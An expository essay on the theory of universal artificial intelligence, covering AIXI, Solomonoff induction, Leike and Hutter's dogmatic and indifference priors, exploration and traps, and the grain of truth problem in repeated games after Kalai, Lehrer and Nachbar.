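# AIXI, Solomonoff induction and the grain of truth problem

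## Solomonoff induction, AIXI and the assumption that the prior contains the true world

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that learns to act well in an unknown world, given unlimited computing power. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. It combines a planning rule, which picks the action with the highest expected reward, with Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Solomonoff induction averages over the forecasts of every computer program. Nobody can run AIXI, but researchers use it as a precise account of what a perfectly rational learner would do, and they can prove theorems about it.

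Both theories are Bayesian. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses about the world, gives each a weight (the prior), and shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predict well. The standard guarantee that such a learner ends up predicting correctly requires the true world to be among the hypotheses, a condition called realizability. Solomonoff and Hutter tried to keep this requirement from being restrictive by including every computable world. But a world that contains a second agent as powerful as AIXI is outside that set. This gap leads to the grain of truth problem, which is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best strategies of Bayesian agents whose priors range over that same class. The gap also affects whether Bayesian theory can describe advanced agents at all, since such agents would have to deal with others like themselves.

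### Prediction with a mixture

The simplest case is a sequence of bits that a learner tries to predict one at a time. A hypothesis ν gives a probability to each possible next bit, given the bits so far. The product of these probabilities is ν(x), the probability of the whole string x. A learner with a hypothesis class and a positive weight w(ν) on each member predicts with the weighted average of them all, the mixture:

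ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x)

Each new bit multiplies the weight of a hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that bit, and the learner then rescales the weights to sum to one. Since no term in the sum is negative, the sum is at least as large as any single term:

ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x)

This property is dominance, and most of the theory depends on it. If the data come from a hypothesis in the class, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, derives this from a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. The predictions converge for claims about the infinite future as well as for the next bit. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a learner who sees one raven after another. If the true world is in the class and all its ravens are black, the learner's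 probability that all ravens are black tends to one, even though the learner has seen only finitely many at any point.

Solomonoff admitted every hypothesis for which there is a program and gave each hypothesis ν the weight 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. If a universal computer, which can run any program, took coin flips as its input, a particular 20-bit program would turn up with probability 2^−20. Using another universal computer would change K by at most a constant, though the constant can be large.

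Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call the assumption that the data come from some computable distribution very weak. Leike adds that current quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and that no evidence suggests an incomputable universe. Sterkenburg is less satisfied, because computability is still an assumption about nature and is hard to evaluate.

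### The K-bit bound

The usual score for probabilistic prediction is log loss. A predictor that gave probability p to the bit that then appeared loses log₂(1/p) bits: nothing if it was certain, one bit if it held both outcomes equally likely. Because the probabilities multiply, the losses add up, and the total loss of ν on a string x is log₂(1/ν(x)). Dominance then limits how far the mixture can fall behind:

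loss of ξ − loss of ν = log₂(ν(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(1/w(ν)) = K(ν)

A hypothesis whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. The mixture's total log loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most 20 bits, however long the sequence runs. Over a million steps, the excess averages at most 0.00002 bits per prediction.

If the hypothesis is deterministic and correct, its loss is zero, and Leike turns the bound into a count of mistakes. Whenever the mixture favors the wrong bit, it gives the right bit a probability of at most one half, so ξ(x) falls by at least half. Since ξ(x) starts no higher than 1 and can never fall below 2^−20, the mixture can make at most 20 mistakes. The bound does not determine when they occur, and the probability the mixture gives the right bit approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function.

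The mixture can make more errors when the source is noisy, because even a predictor that knows the source makes mistakes. If such a predictor makes 10,000 errors on average and the source has a 20-bit program, Leike's general bound implies that the mixture makes at most about 1,080 more on average.

The derivation of the K-bit bound makes no assumption about where x came from, so the bound holds on every sequence, including one that no hypothesis in the class describes. This is the main reply to the charge of non-realizability. If the truth is outside the class, the hypotheses still make forecasts, and the mixture does nearly as well as the best of them on any data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the most recent version of this reply. It lets an adversary choose the data and calls its result a "distribution-free frequentist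 guarantee". Its predictor also has access to all the information that the observer already holds, which reduces the dependence on an arbitrary choice of computer. A rival can then beat the predictor, beyond a constant, only to the extent that the rival's code contains further information about the data.

How useful this bound is depends on the sequence. Leike considers a coin whose bias is an incomputable number. No hypothesis in Solomonoff's class matches that coin exactly, and the mixture's probabilities for its long-run frequency never become correct. But the class contains coins with every rational bias, including some arbitrarily close to the true one, and the mixture's short-range predictions are off only a vanishing fraction of the time. The bound guarantees much less on a sequence that every program predicts badly, because it only compares the mixture with the hypotheses in the class.

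A larger limitation is that the bound applies to prediction, not to the choice of actions. A passive learner's hypotheses are all tested on the same data, but an agent's actions affect which data it sees. Low log loss on those data therefore doesn't limit how much reward the agent missed by not acting differently.

### AIXI and what it learns

In Hutter's setting, at each step t an agent chooses an action aₜ and then receives from its environment a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the latest action. A policy gives the probability of each next action, given the history.

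AIXI carries Solomonoff's mixture over to environments:

ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^−K(ν) · ν(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

The double bar separates the percepts, which the environment produces, from the actions, which the agent supplies. AIXI then chooses its next action by a calculation that goes by the name expectimax:

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ] · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

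The formula is easiest to read from the right. The factor ξ is the mixture's probability for a course of events up to a horizon m, with the past held fixed. The square bracket is the total future reward along that course, with later rewards discounted by the factors γ. Each Σ(e) averages over the possible percepts, and each max(a) selects the agent's best action after it has seen them. The arg max at the front picks the action that starts the best such plan. For an agent that runs forever, m goes to infinity. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it maximizes expected discounted reward under the agent's own mixture, and AIXI is the Bayes-optimal policy for ξ.

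What does AIXI learn? Write V(π, ν) for the value of policy π in environment ν: the expected discounted reward from the present history onwards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Leike proves that for every true environment μ in the class, and every policy π that the agent follows,

V(π, ξ) − V(π, μ) → 0

with probability one as the history grows. This is on-policy value convergence. In the long run the agent correctly estimates what it will earn by going on as it does. The theorem does not extend to what it would earn by doing something else.

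A Bayes-optimal agent can keep choosing the worse action even when its prior includes the true environment. Suppose lever A always gives a reward of 0.6, while lever B gives either 1 every time or 0 every time. The agent assigns probability 0.1 to B always giving 1, and it discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Measured as a discounted average reward, staying with A has value 0.6. Trying B once, and returning to A if B gives 0, has value 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.6) = 0.586. The agent therefore pulls A forever. It predicts its own rewards correctly but never gets evidence about B. If B in fact gives 1, the agent forgoes 0.4 at every step. A more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, would try B. But patience does not solve the problem in general, as Leike and Hutter constructed "dogmatic" priors that make the failure drastic.

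### Where realizability breaks

No computable predictor succeeds on all computable sequences. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence it predicts badly by running it at each step and choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor's log loss is then at least one bit per step. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, and the program that generates it predicts every bit with no loss. Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's program of inductive logic. A mixture over all computable worlds does succeed on all computable sequences, so it is not computable and lies outside its own hypothesis class.

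Solomonoff's theory, in the form that Leonid Levin made rigorous, avoids this by widening the class to include hypotheses that are only lower semicomputable. A program can approximate their probabilities from below, but it may not be able to compute how far off the approximation is. The theory also lets the probabilities sum to less than one, because a program may stop producing output. This wider class contains its own mixture. Hutter's class is the counterpart for environments, and it contains AIXI's ξ.

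Sterkenburg points out that the diagonal argument still applies to the mixture's predictions. A prediction is a ratio of two string probabilities, and this ratio can rise or fall as the approximations of both probabilities rise. Suppose a program could nevertheless approximate the predictions from below. We could then build a sequence by writing ones until the program's lower bound on the probability of another one exceeds one half. This must eventually happen, because the sequence of all ones is computable. We then write a zero and repeat the procedure. The mixture's predictions never converge on the resulting sequence, which is computable, and this contradicts the mixture's success on all computable sequences.

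The predictions are therefore only limit computable. A program's successive answers converge to the right value, but there is no general way to tell when they are close. Anyone who wants to use the predictions has to stop the program at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable, and Putnam's argument against computable predictors applies to it.

AIXI adds planning to prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that it is incomputable for every choice of universal computer. Suppose AIXI were computable. Then an environment that simulates AIXI, gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and gives reward 1 forever after the first departure is also computable. This environment therefore has some positive weight w in AIXI's prior. AIXI receives reward 0 in it at every step, so by on-policy convergence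 its estimate of its future reward eventually falls below w. But the environment is consistent with every percept, so its weight is still at least w, and so is AIXI's estimate of the value of departing. AIXI would then have to depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

How far AIXI lies beyond computation depends on details of the definition:

| Object | What a program can do |
|---|---|
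| Solomonoff's probability for a whole string | Approach it from below |
| Solomonoff's prediction of the next bit | Approach it in the limit, from either side |
| AIXI with Hutter's original infinite-horizon value | For some universal computers, not even approach it in the limit, even if slightly suboptimal actions are acceptable |
| AIXI with a revised value function, to within any fixed ε of the best value | Approach it in the limit |

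The original definition of value counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever, but environments in Hutter's class may end. Leike and Hutter's revision counts every reward the agent receives. Exact optimality is a further problem because a program may never determine whether two actions have exactly the same value.

A world that shows the agent each move of a second AIXI is not in Hutter's class. If it were, a program could approximate the probability of each possible move from below until one estimate passed one half. That move would be the second AIXI's, so the program would compute AIXI, which is impossible. Limit computability is not enough for membership, because the class requires approximation from below.

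No AIXI agent could exist in a computable universe. The gap is harmless for a single agent outside a computable world, but it becomes a problem when the theory has to describe several such agents together, or an agent that is itself part of the world.

### Agents inside the world

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant emphasize the second of these cases in *Embedded Agency* (2019). An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot hold the whole world, itself included, as one of its hypotheses. This objection would apply even if everything in the world were computable, because a short program might describe a vast universe that an agent inside it lacks the means to run in full. The K-bit bound answers the objection only in part. It guarantees good prediction relative to the hypotheses that the agent can handle, but it does not address how the agent should choose its actions.

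AIXI avoids the objection because it is separate from its environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not expect the game to change them. They study the most direct way to make AIXI part of its environment. Their "joint AIXI" applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole record of actions and percepts, so it uses the same hypotheses to predict both. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail.

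The proof uses a very simple environment in which each percept is a copy of the action just taken. For a certain infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the correct percepts goes to zero as the number of steps grows. The ordinary AIXI mixture always assigns them at least some fixed positive probability, because it includes the copying environment as a hypothesis and takes the actions as given. Joint AIXI's mixture therefore lacks the dominance property that the standard guarantees depend on.

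This does not contradict the K-bit bound, which limits the total loss over actions and percepts together. A mixture that predicts the actions unusually well can stay within the bound while its loss on the percepts, the part that matters for an agent, grows without limit.

Rescaling the mixture's next-symbol probabilities so that they sum to one repairs part of the failure. Joint AIXI then learns to predict every deterministic environment in Hutter's class, whatever actions are taken, provided the history never ends. Whether a similar result holds for stochastic environments is an open problem.

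Both results assume that an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter do this because AIXI's actions come from a process outside its hypothesis class, so there are almost no useful guarantees about them. The harmful action sequence is incomputable, and joint AIXI might never produce it, so nobody yet knows whether the agent would behave well in ordinary environments. Wyeth and Hutter favor reflective AIXI, a variant whose larger hypothesis class lets the agent learn its own policy.

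## Leike and Hutter's bad priors: an agent can have the truth in its prior and still fail

AIXI's prior gives positive weight to every computable environment, so realizability holds in any computable world. Leike and Hutter show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that this does not guarantee good behavior. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, they construct a prior that meets every formal requirement and makes AIXI follow that policy, as long as AIXI expects the policy to earn more than some tiny amount.

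### The dogmatic prior

The construction starts from an ordinary mixture ξ and a computable policy π. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that depends on whether the agent obeys π. While it does, ν produces percepts with exactly the probabilities that ξ gives them. After the first departure from π, ν gives reward 0 forever, which they call hell. Since π is computable and a program can approximate ξ from below, ν already belongs to Hutter's class. Leike and Hutter only increase its weight:

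ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Every environment keeps a positive weight, so ξ′ is still a universal mixture. The two coefficients can sum to less than one, because only their ratio matters. With ε = 0.01, ν outweighs the whole original mixture by 100 to 1. This prior is called dogmatic because the agent follows π as if it were an ideology, in order to avoid hell.

Suppose the agent follows π. On every history that π can produce, ν and ξ assign the same probabilities to the percepts, so Bayesian updating leaves the ratio of their weights at 100 to 1. The added environment, ν, therefore keeps 1/(1 + ε) = 1/1.01 of the posterior, or about 99%. Good predictors still gain weight within ξ, but ν copies ξ on these histories, so its predictions improve equally. The two differ only in what follows a departure from π, so the agent never receives evidence that favors one over the other.

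Departing is worth 0 in ν and at most 1, the highest possible value, in ξ. Its expected value is at most

0.9901 × 0 + 0.0099 × 1 = 0.0099

Following π has the same value in ν as in ξ. Whenever that value exceeds 0.01, following π is the only Bayes-optimal choice, so the agent can deviate only when it expects almost no reward from π.

In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses the next bit of a sequence and receives reward 1 for each correct guess. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right. It earns 1/3 per step on average, so the agent follows it and does worse than it would by tossing a coin. The rewards reveal each bit, so the agent's mixture can learn to predict the sequence almost perfectly. The agent still gives answers that it expects to be wrong, because it is 99% sure that any other answer leads to hell. An agent that cares only about the next reward escapes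 this because following π is worth almost nothing to it when π's next guess is almost certainly wrong.

If the sequence is computable, the true environment is in the prior and on-policy convergence holds, so the agent fails because it explores too little. ν gives probability zero to any positive reward after a departure, so a single such reward would eliminate ν and return the agent to its original mixture.

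### Why prediction is safer than action

The weights 2^−K depend on which universal machine runs the programs, so a dogmatic prior is equivalent to an odd choice of machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that in prediction, this choice changes the probability of any string by at most a constant factor.

After rescaling, the dogmatic mixture gives every course of events at least 1/101 of the probability that ξ gives it. Its total log loss therefore exceeds that of ξ by at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits, however long the sequence. But the same change of prior can make an agent lose most of its reward at every step, because its false belief is about data it never collects.

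*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) replies that bad decisions do not contradict Solomonoff's optimality results, since his error bounds are finite but can be arbitrarily large on a particular sequence. That is correct, but the bound does not have to be large here, because a difference of 6.7 bits is enough to cause a loss that never ends.

Under Leike and Hutter's indifference prior, every policy is optimal for an agent with a lifetime of m steps. With two possible actions, the machine that defines the prior treats the first m bits of each program as a mask and swaps the agent's action for the other one wherever the mask has a 1. All masks have equal weight, so the mixture predicts the same percepts whatever the agent does. The construction no longer works if the lifetime exceeds m.

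### Two claims of optimality

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

This sum is the value of π in the mixture, so AIXI scores highest by definition if the agent and the measure use the same machine. Otherwise the score can be almost anything. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. We can also keep AIXI fixed and choose a measure that gives weight 1 − ε to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most ε, while the best policies score at least 1 − ε. With a suitable machine, a policy that does nothing scores within ε of the maximum.

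*From AGI to ASI* (2026) defends a relative form of the optimality claim, that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior. It adds that this prior is "not an arbitrary choice", because algorithmic information theory motivates it from first principles. Those principles favor short programs but don't determine which language to write them in, and Leike and Hutter use that freedom to get their results.

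Pareto optimality does not depend on how environments are weighted. A policy is Pareto optimal if no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy is too. If a rival beats a policy π in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. Another environment can reproduce that history and then give reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse than π there, so it does not dominate π. This environment is computable even if π is not, because it needs to store only one history and one action.

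### The search for a natural machine

One reply is that nobody would choose such a machine and that AIXI should use a natural one, but "natural" is hard to define. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive weights for universal machines from how easily they simulate one another. He defined a random walk among the machines, in which a move between two machines is more probable the shorter the compiler that lets one run the other's programs. A stationary distribution of this walk would have ranked the machines without an arbitrary choice, but no such distribution exists.

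Another proposal is to accept only machines with short compilers to and from a reference machine. In Leike and Hutter's constructions, simulating the original machine on the indifference machine takes at most m extra bits, which is a lot for a long-lived agent. On the dogmatic machine, it takes at most log₂(1/ε) bits, rounded up, or 7 bits for ε = 0.01. The compiler in the other direction is also short if π is simple. A limit on compiler length would therefore exclude many indifference priors but admit simple dogmas. It also requires choosing a reference machine, which was the original problem.

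Leike later found a case that no test of this kind can detect. AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, runs only programs that provably never overstate their own value. Leike's machine first spends some steps searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard formal theory of the whole numbers, and would output an impossibly high value if it found one. If the theory is consistent, the machine's outputs are identical to the original machine's. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl never verifies any program and never acts.

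Even with a satisfactory universal Turing machine, a milder form of the problem would remain. Laurent Orseau proved that no Bayes-optimal agent, whatever its prior, learns to act optimally in every computable environment. At some point the agent decides that its current policy is good enough and stops exploring, so it misses any later improvement elsewhere.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which this looks sensible. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks it 50% likely that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, which beats never trying it. After a failure at step 100, the agent is about 99% sure that the second action will never give a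 reward. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying. If the second action starts giving 1 at step 150, the agent never finds out.

### Adding exploration

The other reply is to change how the agent acts. The aim is asymptotic optimality, which means that the gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value from the same history should shrink to zero in every environment in the class, whatever the prior weights. To achieve this, an agent must keep exploring, each time for long enough to reach rewards many steps away. The relevant length is the effective horizon, the number of steps that account for nearly all the discounted reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the next 44 steps account for 99% of it.

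Thompson sampling draws one environment from the posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for an effective horizon, and then draws again. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, about one draw in a hundred comes from the original mixture, and the agent then acts as if hell did not exist. The true environment's weight never goes to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and testing the best policy for it.

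Tor Lattimore's BayesExp usually maximizes expected reward, but it explores for a whole effective horizon when it expects an exploratory policy to shift its posterior by more than a slowly falling threshold. Testing whether the dogmatic hell is real has an expected information gain of about 0.08 bits, so BayesExp will depart from π once the threshold falls below that. Cohen and colleagues describe a related agent, Inq, that explores at random with a probability that depends on the expected information gain.

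| Agent | What happens to the gap | Condition on discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Its expected size goes to zero | None |
| BayesExp | Its average over time goes to zero | Effective horizon grows more slowly than time |
| Inq | It goes to zero with probability one | Geometric or similar |

Leike and Hutter had listed Inq's guarantee as impossible, but the proof they relied on covers only deterministic policies.

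All this exploration loses reward. Leike considers a bandit problem where one arm always gives slightly less than 1. Of the n other arms, one gives 1 and the rest give 0, but the agent doesn't know which one is best. With 1,000 such arms, 1,000 steps and a safe reward of 0.999, the Bayes-optimal agent takes the safe arm and loses 1 in total compared with always choosing the best arm, while Thompson sampling loses about 500.

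Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use a much simpler form of exploration. Their agent, AIQI, predicts its own future reward for each action without modeling the environment. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small constant probability it acts at random. Every short sequence of actions therefore keeps a fixed positive probability, so the agent learns about the alternatives as it learns about its own behavior. The gap eventually stays below any chosen tolerance. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, one random action in a thousand is enough. But AIQI's hypotheses must include the rewards its own policy will produce, and that policy depends on its predictions. This is a form of the grain of truth problem, and Kim and Lee rely on reflective oracles to solve it.

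### Traps

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent's performance with the best it could do from where it is now. An agent that has fallen into a trap, where every action earns 0 reward forever, counts as optimal because nothing better is possible. Leike notes that an asymptotically optimal agent even has to explore the traps, since they might contain high rewards.

Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem about agents that meet Inq's standard. If such an agent tried some course of action only finitely often, there would be another computable environment that matches everything it has seen but gives maximal reward forever after one more try. The agent has to do well there too, so it must try everything infinitely often. If each try carries at least a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 tries is below 1%, and it approaches zero as the tries continue. With probability one,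 the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it loses access to every opportunity to destroy itself. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings near-maximal reward forever. A slightly weaker version holds for BayesExp's standard.

The danger is much smaller where mistakes are reversible. If the harm from past mistakes fades over time and the discounting is suitable, Leike proves that Thompson sampling's average loss per step goes to zero. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests a different agent in dangerous environments. This agent assigns no probabilities to whether its world is safe or risky, and maximizes its worst-case value. In mostly risky worlds, it behaved almost exactly like a Bayesian agent with a correct prior. Such caution would not cure dogmatism,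 though, because if hell is among the possibilities, the worst-case value of departing from π is always 0.

Cohen and colleagues prefer to leave exploration to a mentor, who might be a human. Their agent, Mentee, lets the mentor choose its actions when it expects to learn enough from the mentor's choices. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. The mentor does not have to be an expert, but safe exploration again depends on realizability, because Mentee's prior over policies must give positive weight to the mentor's actual policy.

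## Bayesian players in repeated games: when they learn to predict each other and when they cannot

Mentee's prior has to include the policy of a mentor who is not trying to predict Mentee. But in a game, the players learn about each other at the same time, which makes realizability much harder to secure. The phrase "grain of truth" comes from game theorists' work on this problem in the 1990s.

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice, called the stage game, at every step. They move simultaneously, then see each other's actions and collect payoffs. Each player tries to maximize a discounted sum of its payoffs. Game theorists call a policy a strategy. To each player, the opponents are the environment and their actions are the percepts.

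A best response is a strategy that earns the highest expected payoff against the opponents' strategies, or against a belief about them. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the strategies the others actually use. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy.

### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that Bayesian players can reach equilibrium by learning. Each player starts with a prior over the opponents' strategies, updates it on the actions observed, and plays a best response. Players need to know their own payoffs but not anyone else's. The demanding condition is that each prior must contain a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive weight, however small, to the strategies the other players actually use. Then, for every ε > 0,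 play eventually comes arbitrarily close to that of some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, though not always the same one. A weaker condition, absolute continuity, is also sufficient. It requires each player to assign positive probability to every event, including events about the infinite future, that has positive probability under the actual strategies.

The proof first shows that the players' forecasts merge with the true distribution over play. Each player's prior puts positive weight on the opponents' actual strategies, so it dominates the true distribution and Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies. As with AIXI, the forecasts converge only along the path that play takes, so a player may remain wrong about how the opponents would respond to a move that nobody makes.

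Best responses to accurate forecasts still produce play close to an equilibrium, despite these errors. Suppose a player avoids some action because of a false belief that the opponent would punish it. We can replace the opponent's strategy with one that acts the same on the actual path but punishes that action. The player's strategy is a best response to this new strategy, and play has not changed. Doing the same for every player gives an approximate equilibrium with nearly the same play. False fears can therefore sustain an equilibrium, much as the fear of hell keeps a dogmatic AIXI obedient, so the theorem doesn't guarantee good results.

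Kalai and Lehrer left open whether play must also approach exact equilibria. Levy (2014), in *Limits to Rational Learning*, answered with a six-player counterexample. At certain rare steps, four of the players must randomize. Each is indifferent between actions only if the product of the other three's deviations from a fair coin toss equals the probability that a fifth player takes a certain action. The fifth player never takes it at these steps, but the four assign it a small probability, say 0.001, so each deviates by the cube root of that, 0.1.

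The mistaken probabilities shrink fast enough for the beliefs to keep their grain of truth. The cube roots of these probabilities shrink more slowly, and an observer who saw the infinite record of play could distinguish it with certainty from the play of any exact equilibrium. Still, the deviation at any single late step is tiny. The example also depends on finely tuned payoffs, and Levy leaves open whether it could occur in typical games.

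### What a grain of truth assumes

Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, argue that assuming absolute continuity means assuming much of the agreement it is supposed to explain, although the condition looks mild because it only stops players from ruling out things that can happen. They give another proof of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, using bets. Suppose Ann is sure that a coin is fair and Bob is sure that it lands heads 60% of the time. Ann pays Bob 9 on heads, and Bob pays Ann 11 on tails. Each expects to win 1 per toss. By the law of large numbers, each is also certain of winning 1 per toss on average in the long run, which the other considers impossible.

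Absolute continuity rules out any disagreement that keeps recurring, because it would allow a series of bets like this. But then the two must agree in advance about which long-run averages are possible, and about every other statistic that converges.

Players could satisfy the condition by drawing their strategies from a shared countable list and giving each strategy positive weight. Miller and Sanchirico object that this depends mostly on the choice of list, because there are uncountably many strategies and players have no clear reason to agree on the same list. A universal prior offers one answer by listing everything computable, but the players' best responses must also be on the list.

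The repeated prisoner's dilemma has a list of strategies with this property. At each step, both players earn 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. Each strategy on the list cooperates until a set step or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. One strategy on the list has no set step, so it never defects first.

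Suppose a player is sure that the opponent will stop cooperating at step 10. Stopping at step 9 earns 5 instead of 3 at that step and costs nothing later. Stopping at step 8 would bring the 5 forward but leave only 1 for step 9. With a discount factor of δ, stopping at step 9 is better if

3 + 5δ > 5 + δ

which holds for any δ above one half. The best response is therefore to stop at step 9, and this strategy is on the list. The same is true if the player is unsure when the opponent will stop. Every strategy on the list answers a defection with permanent defection, so the only choice is when to defect first. Two players who give every strategy on the list positive weight each have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

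This property fails if we add tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last action. For a player with a discount factor of 0.6 who is nearly certain of facing tit for tat, alternating between defection and cooperation is worth about 7.8, compared with 7.5 for constant cooperation and 6.5 for constant defection. No strategy on the enlarged list starts with a defection and then cooperates. We could add one that does, but the best responses to the new list might again lie outside it.

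### Nachbar's evil twin

In many games, even a broad list does not solve the problem, as Nachbar (1996) showed in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*. One of these games is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. The matcher earns 1 if the coins agree, the mismatcher earns 1 if they differ, and the other player earns 0. Either player can guarantee an expected payoff of 0.5 by tossing a fair coin, and the only equilibrium of a single round is for both to do so.

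Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, gives a more general theorem about the sets of strategies that the players consider possible. It shows that three reasonable properties conflict:

- Learnability means that whichever strategies from these sets the players use, their forecasts of each other's next action become accurate, except perhaps at a vanishing fraction of steps.
- Consistency means that each player's own set contains a best response to that player's belief, or at least strategies that come arbitrarily close to one.
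- Diversity means that the sets include simple variants of their members. For every deterministic strategy in one player's set, the other player's set has strategies that copy its moves or reverse them. For every strategy that randomizes, the same set has a deterministic one that uses only actions to which the randomizing strategy gives more than some minimum probability.

Suppose the matcher uses a deterministic strategy s. By diversity, the mismatcher's set includes an "evil twin" that always shows the opposite side to s. Against this twin, the matcher earns 0 at every step, and by learnability it comes to predict the twin's moves. With a discount factor of 0.9, the effective horizon is 44 steps. Once the matcher assigns a probability of at least 99.9% to each of the twin's moves in those steps, its expected payoff from continuing with s is at most about 0.05 per step. Choosing sides by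 a fair coin flip would guarantee an expected payoff of 0.5 per step, so s is not a best response.

The argument works even if the twin never appears, because the matcher's prior gives positive probability to every finite stretch of play against the twin, and a best response must stay optimal after any history the player considers possible. Since s could be any deterministic strategy in the set, none of them is a best response. Randomizing does not help, because a player who randomizes optimally must be indifferent between the actions, so the deterministic variant would be optimal too. This last step fails in the later construction with reflective oracles, so the theorem does not apply to it. Some of its randomizing strategies have no deterministic variant in the class.

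The argument works for every discount factor in games where an opponent who knew a player's moves in advance could hold that player to a lower payoff than the player could otherwise guarantee. These games include rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games. In other games where no action is always at least as good as the alternatives, the theorem holds if the players are impatient enough. It does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting always gives a higher payoff in a single round.

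The conflict is easy to see when each player is certain that the other shows heads with some fixed probability, independently in each round, and starts with a uniform prior over that probability. Such a player would learn to predict any opponent who behaved this way. After seeing six heads and four tails, the matcher forecasts heads with probability 7/12 and therefore shows heads for certain. The mismatcher also responds to the history with a definite move. Neither player makes independent draws, although each is sure that the other does. In Nachbar's words, it is as though each were certain of being "more sophisticated than his opponent".

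Any set defined by a limit on complexity has the diversity property, because reversing a strategy's moves takes almost no extra computation. The limit might be a memory of the last k steps, or what a randomizing Turing machine can compute. If the set is learnable, a best response has to exceed the limit. The published version of Nachbar's first paper (1997) proved this for randomizing Turing machines, but only for players who care almost exclusively about the current step. The later theorem removes that restriction for matching pennies.

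In that game, players whose priors cover all computable strategies therefore have no computable best response, and neither prior includes the strategy the other player uses. The evil twin has the same role as the adversarial sequence in the diagonal argument against computable predictors.

### Small uncertainty about payoffs

The theorem leaves open whether players outside their opponents' hypothesis classes will always mispredict each other; Nachbar claims only that failure "cannot be ruled out". Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, prove that prediction is certain to fail in some games where players are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs.

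In their version of matching pennies, a small random amount changes each payoff once, before play begins. The players know the distribution of these amounts but see only their own payoffs. Suppose the players care only about the current step, and the matcher earns 1.02 for matching on heads, 0.99 for matching on tails and 0 otherwise. The matcher is then indifferent only if its forecast probability of heads is exactly 0.99/2.01, or about 0.4925. A player's own payoffs carry no information about the opponent, so its forecasts depend only on its prior and the history. Only finitely many histories are possible at any step, so the probability that a forecast ever equals the indifference value is zero.

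Both players therefore choose a definite action at every step. At least one player's forecast must be badly wrong, because if both predicted well, the matcher would show the side that the mismatcher was about to show, and the mismatcher would foresee this and show the other side.

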